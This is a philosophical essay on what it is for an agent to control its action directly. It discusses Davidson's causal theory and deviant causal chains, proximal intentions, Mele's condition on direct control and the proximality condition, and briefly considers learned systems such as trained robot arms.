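# Direct control of action: proximal intentions, intermediate controlling states, and learned systems

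## What does it mean for an agent to control its action?

In the philosophy of action, an agent is a being that can act, and the field's first task is to explain how an action differs from something that merely happens to the agent. The usual starting point is Ludwig Wittgenstein's question of what remains when we subtract the fact that a woman's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. An arm can go up without its owner raising it. A sleeper's arm may rise because someone tickles her, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, or a doctor may lift a patient's arm to look at the elbow. The arm may follow exactly the same path each time, but when the woman raises it herself, she controls where it goes. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd holds that a being that cannot exercise control is not an agent. He also complains that philosophy lacked a general account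 of control, and then offers his own.

### The causal theory of action

Perhaps the most popular answer to Wittgenstein's puzzle is the causal theory of action, according to which behaviour is an action if a suitable mental state of the agent causes it in the right way. Its modern form comes from papers that Davidson (2001) collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, the earliest from 1963. On this view, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair her primary reason and claims that it causes the action.

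A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without acting for that reason. Suppose a driver approaching a turn raises his arm. He wants to signal and believes that raising his arm will do it, but he might have raised it to wave at a friend instead. When someone does act for a reason, something has to connect the reason to the action, and Davidson could find no better candidate than causation. Some of his opponents explain an action by its goal and deny that this is a causal explanation. Others credit agents with a causal power that does not reduce to causation by states and events.

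The theory also needs a way to count actions. Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. For Davidson, the man has performed one action, which can be described in all four ways. He flipped the switch intentionally and did not alert the prowler intentionally, but the event is still his action because it is intentional under at least one description.

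Davidson at first tried to explain action with desires and beliefs alone. Most causal theorists now put an intention between the reason and the movement, because a desire doesn't settle what a person will do. A man may want clean teeth, know that a dentist would clean them, and still stay at home all year. He sets off only when he intends to go.

### Why a matching cause is not enough

Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for the theory in a 1973 paper. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go, and he did not let go intentionally. Yet the case meets all the simple theory's conditions, because he has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and together they cause a movement that fits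 them both.

Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, breaks the causal route into steps. The climber's desire and belief make him think about letting go, the thought makes him nervous, and the nervousness opens his hand. Magill finds the same sequence in a case of Harry Frankfurt's, in which a man at a party intends to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, but his hands tremble and he spills it by accident. Both men make the movement they had in mind, but only by luck, since nervousness could just as easily have made the climber clutch the rope.

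Giving the climber a firmer state of mind than a wish does not solve the problem. Davidson anticipated this move. Even if the climber's belief and desire first produce a further desire to loosen his hold, we still have to explain how that desire caused him to loosen it. Replacing the desire with an intention doesn't help either. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that the story can be retold so that the climber forms the intention to let go immediately and then loses control of his hands.

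A causal chain is deviant when it runs from an intention to matching behaviour that the agent still does not perform intentionally. The climber's case is one of basic deviance, in which the problem lies between the mental state and the bodily movement. The problem can also lie in the movement's later effects. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he means to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman caused the death he wanted, but hardly anyone would say that he killed his victim intentionally. He did pull the trigger intentionally, whereas the climber did nothing intentionally under any description.

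Other writers speak of primary and secondary deviance, or of internal and external deviance. The terms "internal" and "external" are misleading, as a case that Keil quotes from Ralf Stoecker shows. A man with nausea injects himself with a substance that has no effect, but he is so clumsy with the needle that the pain makes him vomit, and this settles his stomach. The causal chain goes astray inside his body, but his case belongs with the gunman's because he used the needle intentionally and the deviance came afterwards.

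A promising repair for deviance in later effects is to require that the result come about roughly as the agent planned. This would exclude the gunman's case, because his plan did not involve pigs. Davidson was unsure whether the repair would work, and Keil observes that no course of events matches a plan in every detail, so the requirement must specify how large a departure is too large. The repair seems not to help with the climber, because people seldom plan how an intention will set their fingers moving, and so there is little for the nervous route to depart from.

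Davidson thought the problem of basic deviance was insurmountable, and he left the words "in the right way" unanalyzed. Keil defends him, arguing that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains, any more than there is between a medicine's main effects and its side effects; a side effect is an effect that nobody wanted. The comparison fits the gunman better than the climber. The climber got exactly the effect he wanted but had lost control of his hand, and that loss of control seems to be a fact about him and his hand, regardless of what anyone wanted. Most later causal theorists have tried to give the analysis that Davidson did not.

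### From plan to movement

An ordinary action that goes well makes it easier to see where control might lie. Suppose that at breakfast a woman decides to drive to her sister's house at six that evening. From then on she has a distal intention, an intention to do something later. It settles what she will do that evening, so she stops considering the cinema. It also lets her plan around the drive, for example by buying petrol at lunchtime.

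At six she is in the driver's seat with the key in the ignition, and she intends to start the car now. This is a proximal intention, which in the simplest case is an intention one has now to do something now. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, draws the same contrast with the same example, and adds that intending to start the car now does not guarantee that one will start it. The battery may be flat, for instance. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, also count as proximal an intention to begin something at once and an intention to continue something already under way, as when a person considers turning off a film and decides to keep watching.

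Philosophers disagree about whether the woman's breakfast intention produces a second, new state at six o'clock. McDowell (2011), in *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, thinks it does not. On his account, when a pedestrian sees the light turn green and steps off the kerb, the intention she already had becomes an intention in action. It is still an intention to cross the street, not an intention to move her legs in a certain way. This disagreement matters less for control than it may seem to, because the state, whether new or old, has to make the woman's hand move, and the climber's case shows that it can do so in the wrong way.

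A driver starts her car by turning the key, and she turns the key by turning her hand. She does nothing else as a means to turning her hand, so turning it is a basic action, one that a person performs without performing another action as a means to it. Davidson accepts that contracting her forearm muscles causes her hand to turn, but he argues that making this happen is the same action as turning her hand, not a separate one she performs as a means to it. He held that all basic actions, which he calls primitive, are bodily movements, if "movement" is understood broadly enough to include standing still and even deciding.

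The proximal intention is also a controlling state, a state that starts, steers or stops behaviour through what it represents as to be done. It represents starting the car as to be done, sets her hand moving, and lets her stop when the engine catches. Other controlling states may also be at work. An intention to start the car does not specify the angle of the wrist or the pressure of the thumb, so something else must supply these details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes motor schemata, stored patterns of movement that people use automatically to carry out their intentions. The climber's nervousness caused his hand to open, but it was not a controlling state because it did not represent opening the hand as to be done.

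Not everyone accepts that every intentional action involves a proximal intention. Ann Bumpus, for example, ties intentions to planning and reasoning about means, and thinks many spontaneous actions happen without intentions. Mele and colleagues surveyed 197 people in the United States, recruited online, to test how ordinary speakers see the matter. In one story, a driver slams on the brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls off the front seat. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), participants gave an average of 5.94 to the statement that she intended to slam on the brakes and 6.32 to the statement that she did it intentionally. The corresponding averages for making her lunch fall were 1.50 and 1.60. People evidently speak of intending even when there is no time to plan. The results are good evidence of how people use the word "intend", but weaker evidence of what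 causes such actions. Mele himself has argued that whether every such case involves a proximal intention is partly a question for neuroscience.

Control also differs from the feeling of control. Magill notes that when a person clenches her fist, she seems to be somehow inside the movement and in charge of it, rather than giving an order that her fingers obey. A theory of action may have to explain that feeling, but it cannot define control by it, because experiments have shown that the feeling and the exercise of agency do not always occur together.

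### Learned systems, and the question of direct control

Controlling states may also exist outside human beings. The hardest candidates to judge are learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or reward rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Most are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers used in these calculations, called weights, determine which output follows from which input. To train a network, engineers start with more or less random weights, run the network on many examples, score its outputs, and use a procedure such as gradient descent to shift the weights slightly towards values that would have scored better. If the outputs are actions in an environment, the score is usually called a reward, and the learned rule that maps the system's observations to its actions is called its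 policy. For example, the policy of a robot arm that has learned to lift cups takes in a camera image and the joint angles many times a second and outputs commands for the motors. Nobody wrote down how the gripper should close or wrote in an intention to lift the cup. Whether the system nonetheless has such an intention depends partly on what it takes to have a mental state. On Daniel Dennett's view, it is enough that attributing intentions to the system predicts its behaviour well, whereas realists also require internal states with the right content.

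Philosophers disagree about how an intention must be related to behaviour for the agent to control that behaviour directly, rather than only by controlling something else. The intention must do more than cause behaviour that matches it, or the climber would have been in control of his hand. Alfred Mele proposes that the intention to act now, or the agent's coming to have it, must be the immediate cause of the start of the action. Other philosophers look instead to whether the agent guides the movement as it happens, or to whether a different intention would have led to a different movement. These proposals lead to different conclusions when an intention sets up a further controlling state, perhaps in another person or in a trained robot arm, and that state then guides events to exactly the result the agent intended.

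## When is control direct, and when does it run through something else?

Joe ties a rope around a log and drags it to a woodpile. He controls where the log goes only by controlling the rope, and he controls the rope only by moving his arms and legs. Moving his arms doesn't seem to require him to control anything else first. In *Direct control*, Mele (2016) uses this example to work out what philosophers mean when they say that agents directly control what they do. Writers on free will often say this, but he found that they had said surprisingly little about what direct control is.

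Mele proposes a condition that any account of direct control should respect, though he does not attempt a full account and knows of none. A person who directly controls X does not control it only by controlling something that does not include X. Joe controls the log only by controlling the rope, and the rope only by controlling his bodily movements, so he controls neither directly. His control over the movements seems to meet the condition.

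In another version, Joe ties the rope around his right arm and lifts that arm by raising the rope with his left. Under the condition, he directly controls his left arm, but he controls the rope and his right arm only indirectly. The condition concerns how he controls the arm on this occasion, so it doesn't matter that the right arm is part of his body or that he could have raised it in the ordinary way a moment earlier.

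The clause about inclusion is needed for cases like Joe raising both arms at once. We might say that he controls his right arm by controlling the pair, which is something other than his right arm. Without the clause, he would lose direct control over his right arm just because he raised the left one too. The word "only" allows some of an agent's control to be direct even when the rest runs through something else. For example, if Joe's right arm is weak and he helps it up with his left hand, he controls it partly through the hand and partly in the usual way.

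The condition rules out direct control where a person controls something only through something else, but it does not establish whether she has any control. Davidson's climber, whose nervousness made his hand open, did not open it by controlling something else. He still lacked direct control over his hand, because he was not controlling it at all.

### Movements or actions?

To say that Joe exercised direct control sounds incomplete until we know what he controlled. Suppose he raises his arm to vote at a meeting. One answer is that he directly controlled the motions of his arm, which are not actions but are intrinsic to the action of raising it. Mele calls this conception "Bishop-style", after the philosopher John Bishop, and adds to it the claim that nobody ever directly controls an action. The other answer is that Joe directly controlled the action of raising his arm. Mele calls this conception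 "Knight-style", as a chess joke.

The same choice arises for decisions. Mele takes deciding to be the momentary action of forming an intention. On the Bishop-style view, a woman who decides to rent a flat directly controls her acquisition of the intention to rent it. On the Knight-style view, she directly controls her deciding.

A Knight-style theorist has to explain what controlling an action consists in. If Joe controlled his arm-raising by doing some further thing, his control over it would be indirect. Mele suggests that the theorist should reply that Joe's exercise of direct control over raising his arm just is his raising it. This reply stops the regress, but it means that saying Joe directly controlled his basic action adds very little to saying that he performed it. Mele warns that Knight-style control may sound more impressive than it is.

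Some readers will think that the Bishop-style view leaves too much out, since people seem to control both which decision they make and which intention they end up with. Mele answers on the Bishop-style theorist's behalf with the example of a man who is moving to another state and wonders whether to buy a house or rent. The man visits houses, questions an estate agent and compares prices, and in doing so he indirectly controls what he will decide. If he can still decide either way for good reasons when he decides, then in directly controlling his acquisition of one intention he also directly controls which of the two he acquires.

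On Davidson's view, Joe's pulling the rope and his moving the log are one action, so it is odd to say that he controls one only by controlling the other. Mele avoids this problem by saying that Joe controls what he does under the description "moves the log" only by controlling it under the description "pulls the rope". Philosophers such as Alvin Goldman, who count the pulling and the moving as two actions, can simply say that Joe controls the moving only by controlling the pulling.

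Mele ties both conceptions to basic action as a working assumption. A Knight-style theorist can hold that people directly control all of their basic actions and nothing else, and a Bishop-style theorist can say the same of the events intrinsic to those actions. The two views agree about whether control is direct in the case of Joe's log and in most other cases.

### Direct control can fail

According to an argument that Bishop attributes to Peter van Inwagen and considers very bad, any element of chance rules out control. In the argument's example, a machine flashes a red or a green light, each with a probability of one half, whenever someone pushes its button. The person pushing the button has no control over which light flashes. Likewise, if a person's reasons only make her behaviour probable, she is supposed to have no control over it. Bishop replies that the analogy is false because the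 flash is an outcome of an action, whereas pressing the button is an action, and the person exercises direct control in performing it.

Mele separates direct control from complete control, which is control that cannot fail. In his example, Sol is taking part in a neuroscience experiment. At each signal he decides on the spot whether to press the Q key or the P key, and presses it straight away. A randomizer in the keyboard always creates a small chance that the key will stick before it touches the switch beneath, so Sol never has complete control over whether he presses a key all the way down. Suppose he tries to press P fully and succeeds. Some philosophers regard this as a basic action, and they can say that he had direct control over it even though the key could have stuck. Others think that his basic action was only moving his finger, or trying to press the key, and they will say that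 he had direct control over that instead.

Mele's second version moves the randomizer from the keyboard into Sol's brain, so Sol lacks complete control over his finger as well as the key. There is always a small chance that he will form a proximal intention to press a key and then make no attempt and no movement. When he does press the key, he can still have exercised direct control. This seems right, because ordinary people are in much the same position. Muscles cramp and nerves misfire, so if direct control had to be infallible, nobody would have it.

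Direct control is not enough for acting freely either. Mele points out that very young children can act intentionally before they are capable of free action. In his harder case, Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game, and a gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob thinks he should keep his word and does his best to resist right up to noon, but at noon he decides to cheat. Suppose that, with exactly the same past and laws of nature, he might have decided to toss the coin on time. Bob exercised direct control in deciding, but whether his best efforts would succeed looks like a matter of luck, so it is doubtful that he decided freely.

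In his review of Mele's *Aspects of Agency*, Pereboom describes the worry in terms of settling. If prior events leave the decision open, and the agent has no causal power beyond those events, she seems unable to settle which decision occurs. Timothy O'Connor would say that Bob has such a power. Mele doubts that this helps, because how Bob uses the power may be just as much a matter of luck. He suggests that philosophers who want "direct control" to mean something strong enough to guarantee freedom call his own notion "direct control lite". His later article *Direct Versus Indirect* (2021) discusses control together with moral responsibility and free action.

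### Does directness matter?

Shepherd turns Mele's condition into part of a definition. Roughly, a person has voluntary control over something if, without compulsion, her plans for it would succeed often enough across a suitable range of circumstances. She exercises direct voluntary control over it on a particular occasion if three things are true:

- she has voluntary control over it in circumstances of that kind;
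- she exercises enough of that control in bringing it about;
- she does not bring it about by exercising voluntary control over something that does not include it.

Her control is indirect if the first two are true but she brings the result about by controlling something else. Shepherd's definition omits Mele's "only", which makes it stricter, perhaps by accident. When Joe uses his left hand to help raise his weak right arm, Mele's condition allows for some direct control over the right arm, but Shepherd's definition seems to rule it out.

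Shepherd also rejects the link with basic action. He accepts that people may directly control both their actions and the events intrinsic to them, but he thinks control comes before action in the order of explanation. A person's direct control over her arm helps to explain why raising it is a basic action. This order helps a causal theorist explain what the climber lacked. If we defined direct control as people's control over their basic actions, using it to explain what makes a movement an action would be circular.

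Shepherd defines directness but doubts that it matters much. His example is a person who desperately wants to believe something. Philosophers usually ask whether she can form the belief directly, at will. Shepherd thinks it may be more important to ask how much control she has over the belief by any route. He asks why it should matter that a process takes several steps if the control is the same.

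One reason he gives for worrying is that every extra step is another chance to fail. Extra steps do tend to reduce control, but not always. Suppose a man with a tremor can flip a switch with his finger 80 per cent of the time. He can also flip it with a three-step gadget, and each step works 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The gadget works about 86 per cent of the time, so he has more control by the indirect route.

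Shepherd is right that directness does not measure how much control a person has. But anyone who controls anything indirectly must also control something directly. If Joe controls the log by controlling the rope, and the rope by controlling his arms, the series has to end somewhere, or he would have to control infinitely many things to move one log. Shepherd's measure captures how reliably Joe can get the log to the woodpile, but we need the notion of direct control to say where his control begins.

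### Kicking by remote control

Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, gives a reason to doubt that a person who acts intentionally always has direct control over at least the limb she acts with. A nonbasic action is one that a person performs by performing another action as a means, such as lighting a room by flipping a switch. Nearly everyone thinks that the means must constitute the nonbasic action. On that view, lighting the room consists in flipping the switch and is not a separate act that the flipping causes. Kelley argues that a means can also cause the action, as when someone makes herself sneeze by looking up at the sun. On Kelley's view, the sneeze itself can be intentional.

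The main example is Ananya, who lost the normal use of her leg after a stroke and now moves it with a remote control. She sets the speed, direction and path of a kick and presses the buttons. After that she cannot adjust it. Jonny kicks in the usual way. Kelley maintains that both of them kick intentionally, and proposes conditions that are jointly enough for this:

- the movement is the agent's own;
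- she intends to make it, and goes on intending to until it is complete;
- the earlier action is intentional, that intention guides it, and she thinks of it as her way of making the movement;
- the earlier action causes the movement, and not by a deviant route.

The first condition stops the proposal from counting too much as action. If a woman makes somebody else sneeze by pressing a button, the sneeze is not her action, however well she controls it. The last condition is a weakness because Kelley doesn't analyse "deviant", so the proposal relies on a solution to the problem that Davidson thought insoluble.

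An opponent can say that Ananya intentionally causes herself to kick but does not intentionally kick. Kelley accepts a similar description of Atika, who uses a remote control to lift her paralysed arm. "Raising one's arm" may mean doing something that makes one's arm rise, in which case pressing the button counts as raising it. But "kicking" does not mean doing something that makes one's leg fly up. If it did, tapping one's own knee with a reflex hammer would itself be kicking.

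A more serious objection is that Jonny can correct his leg while it moves and Ananya cannot. Kelley calls this ability concurrent control and denies that intentional action always requires it. A blink, a snap of the fingers or the flick of a crumb is over too quickly to correct. A sprinter crosses the finish line intentionally even if her limbs freeze just as she does. In such cases people exercise what Kelley calls future-oriented control, by arranging beforehand for the movement to go as they want.

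The quick movements show that control during a movement is not always necessary, but they are less like Ananya's case than Kelley suggests. Someone who snaps her fingers cannot stop the snap once it starts, but she moves her fingers without doing anything else to make them move, whereas Ananya has to press buttons. Kelley replies that pointing out this indirectness only redescribes the case and does not explain why the kick would not be an action. That is fair, though it mostly shifts the burden of proof to those who deny that the kick is an action.

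Whoever wins that argument, Ananya does not directly control her leg. She controls it only by controlling the buttons, just as Joe controls the log. So if Kelley is right, a person can intentionally move part of her own body without directly controlling it, and showing that Ananya kicked intentionally would not show that her control was direct. She would still directly control the finger on the button.

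Kelley extends the argument to the mind. Galen Strawson holds that in thinking we can do little more than prepare the ground and wait for content to come. Kelley replies that preparing the ground can be a way of judging or deciding intentionally, because it is a means that causes the judgment or decision. This gives the house-hunter's research a larger role than Mele does. Mele counts the research as indirect control over what the man will decide, and treats the decision as a separate, momentary action.

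### Intermediaries and means

Taking Mele's condition a step further would leave people with no direct control over their bodies. Joe's arm moves because his muscles contract, and they contract because nerve signals reach them. If he controls his arm only by controlling those signals, his control over the arm is indirect. The same reasoning applies to whatever produces the signals, so anything he controls directly would have to be further back, past the spinal cord and in the brain.

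This reasoning confuses two kinds of thing that can come between an intention and its result. A causal intermediary is any event in the causal chain between them, while a means is something the agent controls in order to get the result. Nerve signals are intermediaries for Joe, but they are not his means. He has no plan for them, he cannot pick one pattern of signals over another except by picking a different movement, and he may never have heard of them. On Kelley's account, an agent takes a means only if her aim guides what she does and she thinks of what she does as her way of achieving that aim. Joe's pulling on the rope meets both requirements, but nothing he does with his nerves meets either.

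A person can control an effect directly and its cause only indirectly. Suppose a physiology student wants to make a muscle in her forearm contract, and does it by clenching her fist. The contraction causes her fist to close, but she controls the fist directly and the contraction only by clenching it. We therefore cannot find out what someone directly controls by tracing the causes of her movement back to the nearest one.

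Ananya controls the buttons on her remote as a means of kicking, whereas the signal from the remote to her leg is only an intermediary. Her control of the leg is indirect because of the buttons. Suppose Jonny had severed a nerve and surgeons had bridged the gap with a wire that carried the same signals. His kick would then also depend on an artificial part, but he would simply kick, without operating anything. By Mele's condition, he would control his leg as directly as before.

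The line between a means and an intermediary may shift with practice. Someone learning to type looks for each key and places a finger on it as a means to producing the letter. An experienced typist just types the word, and her finger movements are less clearly means for her. This may be one reason philosophers disagree about whether Sol's basic action was pressing the key or moving his finger.

Control is still direct when the agent doesn't use the intermediary as a means, however long the causal route. Mele's requirement of an immediate cause concerns a separate issue, whether it also matters that something comes between an intention and the start of the action. Means are easy to distinguish from other intermediaries in the case of nerve signals, because nerve signals are not controlling states. The distinction is harder to draw when the intermediary is a controlling state. The agent may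 be controlling her movement through that state, as Joe controls the log through the rope, or the state may be part of how she controls the movement.

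## Must an intention to act now be the immediate cause of the action?

Suppose Davidson's climber intends to let go of the rope now. The intention makes him nervous, and his nervousness causes his hand to open. He loses control of his hand because the nervousness comes between his intention and the movement. This isn't indirect control, since he doesn't use his nervousness as a means. In response to such cases, several causal theorists require a proximal intention to be the immediate cause of the start of the action. We can call this requirement the proximality condition.

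### Where the condition comes from

Roderick Chisholm raised the problem of deviant causal chains in 1964. Mele (1987), in *Intentional Action and Wayward Causal Chains*, credits this solution to John Searle, Myles Brand and Irving Thalberg, who published their versions in 1983 and 1984. Brand was the bluntest, insisting in a passage that Keil quotes on "no causal space" between the mental cause and the beginning of the physiological chain. Adams (1989), in *Tertiary Waywardness Tamed*, summarizes Brand's idea as "No gap, no chance of deviance."

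None of the three relied only on closing the gap between intention and action. As Mele notes, they also required the intention to guide the action, and the action to fit the agent's idea of how she would perform it. They insisted, too, that the behaviour be an action in the first place. Mele's example is a chemist who wants to kill a colleague. The thought upsets him so much that his hands shake and cyanide falls into the colleague's tea. Saying that he dropped the poison would be misleading, because it fell from his trembling hands. Searle wanted the intention to stay effective throughout the action. Thalberg shared this interest in what sustains an action, and according to *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, he drew it from Harry Frankfurt, a critic of the causal theory.

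Mele wrote in 1987 that he believed these philosophers had solved the climber's problem, so he accepted their requirement without claiming to have invented it. He does not use the name "proximality condition" in that paper, and it is unclear whether he or a commentator introduced it. His *Springs of Action* (1992) is part of the literature on intentions that guide actions as well as start them.

Mele returned to the climber in *Motivation and Agency* (2003). As Keil reports, Mele describes a class of agents who can perform bodily actions only when acquiring a proximal intention starts the sending of motor signals to the right muscles. In these agents, any alien interference with normal guidance shuts down the motor control system. A nervous climber of this kind might do nothing at all, and would certainly not perform the action of dropping his partner. Mele admits that he has stipulated this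 and leaves open whether human beings work the same way. His position is therefore more cautious than the claim that every intentional action must have a proximal intention as its immediate cause.

The flat claim is still the one to test, because it would settle the most if it were true. A person directly controls a movement of her body only if:

1. she has a proximal intention that fits the movement;
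2. this intention, or her coming to have it, causes her action to start;
3. nothing else comes between that cause and the start of the action.

The second clause mentions both the intention and her coming to have it because they are different kinds of cause. An intention is a state that may last for hours, whereas coming to have one is an event that happens at a particular time. The event more easily explains why a movement starts when it does. The words "only if" make the condition necessary for direct control, but meeting it does not guarantee control.

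### Applying it to the climber

Mele distinguishes several versions of the climber's story, which go wrong at different points. In the simplest, the intention never leads the climber's brain to send any motor signals, and nervousness alone causes the movement. The condition gives the right result here, because the intention doesn't directly cause anything that could count as the start of an action.

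The answer is less obvious if his brain does send the signals for opening the hand, but they unnerve him instead of reaching his muscles. His nervousness may end the intention, or it may leave the intention in place and briefly deprive him of control over his hands. His hand opens either way. If an action starts when the brain sends the signals, then his intention was the immediate cause of an action's start. A defender of the condition therefore has to add that the movement must continue the process that the intention started. The opening of the climber's hand did not, because the signals for it never reached his muscles.

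In the last version, the signals arrive and his fingers start to move. This unnerves him, and his grip loosens. The intention has now immediately started a process that has reached his fingers, but Mele still denies that the climber performs the action of dropping his partner. According to Keil, Mele's reason is that the loosening is not a "direct ballistic continuation" of the motion already under way. A ballistic movement runs its course without correction once launched, like a snap of the fingers, but here the climber's nervousness replaced the movement he had launched with a different one.

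Mele also showed in 1987 that a person can meet the condition and still not do intentionally what he intended to do. In his example, Fred is taking a multiple-choice exam, and he circles letters on the question sheet before copying them onto the answer sheet. On question 45 he is confident the answer is the word "bee", printed next to the letter a. He circles b by an understandable slip, and b happens to be correct. Later he sees the circled b and fills in the space under b on the answer sheet, intending to give the right answer. Neither nervousness nor anything else comes between this intention and the movement of his pencil, and he does exactly what he plans to do at that point. Yet he doesn't intentionally give the correct answer, because his success is too much of an accident. The chain went wrong before Fred formed the intention he acted on, and Mele calls this tertiary waywardness.

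Adams replies that Fred had lost control of whether his answer was correct. Fred's goal was to circle the letter next to "bee", and once he wrongly believed he had done so, he was working with false information. This diagnosis is plausible, but it concerns Fred's control over getting the answer right. He never lost control of his pencil, and he filled in the space under b intentionally. The case refutes Brand's claim to have found sufficient conditions for intentional action, as Mele intended, but it does not count against the proximality condition as a requirement for directly controlling a movement.

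### Where does an action start?

Between Fred's intention and the motion of his pencil, signals travelled from his brain through the spinal cord and along the nerves of his arm, and muscle fibres contracted. If his action was the motion of his hand, then his intention was not its immediate cause. The same would be true of everyone's intentions, so requiring an immediate cause would rule out direct control altogether. Keil also finds the demand for immediacy too restrictive, because a gap in space and time between a mental state and a movement does not normally stop the person from moving intentionally.

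Brand's wording contains an answer, because he wants no gap between the intention and the start of the physiological chain, which is in the brain, well before the hand moves. In Mele's imagined agents, too, acquiring the intention initiates the sending of motor signals. On this reading, the nerves and muscles do not come between the intention and the action, because their activity is part of the action. A drawback is that an action then starts before anyone can see it. If an anaesthetic stopped the signals halfway down a woman's arm, she would have started to raise it although it never moved. That seems acceptable, since it is natural to say that she tried.

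John Bishop suspects that "proximate" causes make no more sense than "proximate" points, a worry Keil repeats. Between any two points on a line there is always another, so no point is next to any other. If a causal process is continuous in the same way, something will always come between the intention and the first motor signal, so putting the start of the action earlier does not help.

A defender can reply that "nothing in between" was not meant to hold at every level of detail. When a man hands a letter to his neighbour, we say that it went straight from one to the other, although it passed through many positions on the way. We would not say so if a third person had carried it between them. Similarly, the firing of nerve cells between an intention and the first motor signal may simply be how an intention causes action in a brain. The climber's nervousness is more like the third person,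 because it is a further state with its own effects on his hands.

I think most readers will find this reply natural, but it changes the condition.

The requirement now forbids some intermediaries and permits others, and Keil says that Brand needs to state exactly what must not happen between the intention and the action. The requirement could exclude anything that takes away the agent's control. But Bishop holds that a causal theory of action may not rely on an unexplained notion of control, and here the explanation of control would be circular. The requirement could instead exclude any further psychological state. That would rule out the nervousness, but it may also rule out states that people need in order to carry out their intentions, such as motor representations, which specify a movement in the detail the motor system needs.

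Physiologists might supply the missing list. Mele suggests that something identifiable goes wrong in the climber's motor control system, and scientists could presumably find out what it is. Keil doubts that they could do this alone. Philosophers would have to tell them, in terms of intentions, which cases are deviant before they could look for a physiological feature that these cases share. He adds that there may be no such feature, only many unrelated malfunctions. His warning is fair, but it is a prediction about the brain, and he concedes that he cannot settle the matter.

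### Starting a movement and steering it

The climber whose fingers had already begun to move presents a different problem. His intention was an immediate trigger but then played no further part. The same can happen without nervousness. Suppose a man reaches for a cup, and as soon as his arm starts to move, a spasm seizes it and carries his hand to the cup along the path he would have taken. He meets the condition at the start but does not control most of the movement.

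The condition is only a necessary one, so its defenders can accept this and add a requirement about the rest of the movement. Brand, Searle and Thalberg each added one by giving the intention a guiding role. Searle's formula is "continuous efficacy of intentional content". Keil ridicules it by applying it to the gunman and the wild pigs, where the gunman can do nothing to keep his intention effective once the bullet has left the gun.

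Adams avoids the joke by limiting the requirement to the agent's own part in the action. Until that part is over, she must get feedback from her movements and be able to use it to correct them. The gunman's part ends when he has pulled the trigger. Adams's own example is a man who intends to drop a precious vase and is so unnerved by the intention that he shakes and drops it. He could not have held on even if he had changed his mind.

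Adding guidance to the causal theory raises the question of whether the same intention both starts and sustains a movement. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises this question about Bishop's version of the theory. A theorist who says yes must defend the idea of a single continuous intention, while one who says no must explain how several intentions work together and respond to feedback. The paper finds the single intention more plausible but notes that Bishop leaves the matter open.

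The proximality condition can account for actions in which a person changes her plan. Suppose a driver starts turning left to enter a side street, sees a cyclist halfway round, and keeps turning to avoid him. Her new intention did not start the turn, but an intention to continue what one is doing also counts as proximal, so a defender can require it to be the immediate cause of the continuation. This reply does not cover the small corrections she constantly makes to the wheel, because she hardly forms a new intention for each one. Starting the movement in the right way may be all the control there is in a snap of the fingers, but it is only a small part of the control in turning a wheel. Some philosophers conclude that guidance matters and the trigger does not.

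### Luck inside the trigger

Brand's solution assumes that a causal chain can go wrong only where something can intervene. Suppose that whenever a man forms a strong intention of any kind, even to sing, the brain activity that constitutes forming it also triggers the signals that open his right hand. One day, while holding a rope, he forms a strong intention to open that hand, and it opens.

Neither nervousness nor anything else comes between his intention and the signals, so he fully meets the proximality condition. But his hand did what he intended only by luck, and he seems to have no more control over it than the climber had.

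A defender might insist that some event must have come between the intention and the action, such as a burst of activity that spread from one part of the brain to another. But in this story the burst is the forming of the intention, so it doesn't come between the two. Imagining the man as one of Mele's agents, whose motor systems shut down when something alien interferes, doesn't help either, because this is how his brain works and nothing alien has interfered.

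It helps to require that the intention start the movement because of its content. An intention to open the hand would have to produce the signals for opening it, and an intention to sing would have to produce different ones. The man's brain fails this test. But sensitivity, the dependence of behaviour on the content of an intention, is then what excludes his case, and immediacy contributes nothing. The climber seems to fail the test too, since his nervousness could have opened his hand whatever he had intended. A theorist who adopts the sensitivity requirement must therefore ask whether she still needs the proximality condition.

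### Can people act without a proximal intention?

Everyone in these examples at least has a proximal intention. Some philosophers think people often act intentionally without one. If they are right, many intentional actions don't meet even the first clause of the condition.

According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do that very thing. Mele and colleagues reject this view and defend a weaker one, which Bratman calls the Single Phenomenon View. On this view, a person who acts intentionally must intend something relevant, but not necessarily exactly what she does. The proximality condition requires more than this weaker view does. Suppose a receptionist decides in the morning to answer the phone whenever it rings. When she picks it up at three o'clock, she has a relevant intention, but she meets the proximality condition only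 if she also intends to pick it up now and that intention immediately starts her hand moving.

Ann Bumpus accepts that there are proximal intentions. Her example is Max, who intends to watch *The X-Files* on Sunday night. When Sunday night comes, his intention gives rise to another, to turn on the television now. But Bumpus ties intentions to planning, and thinks there are too few proximal intentions to account for all intentional actions. For a similar reason, George Botterill questions whether our everyday psychology has any clear place for proximal intentions, since he thinks intentions belong naturally within practical reasoning.

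In a well-known kind of neuroscience experiment, participants repeatedly flex a wrist whenever they feel like it, or press whichever of two buttons they like. Researchers commonly suppose that a proximal intention precedes each movement. Marcela Herdova argued in 2016 that these supposed intentions share too few functions with clear examples of proximal intentions to count as proximal intentions themselves. A participant may still intend to follow the instructions, and this general intention may help to produce every flex. In 2018 Herdova extended the argument to spontaneous actions outside the laboratory, and suggested that some intentional actions are not caused by any intention.

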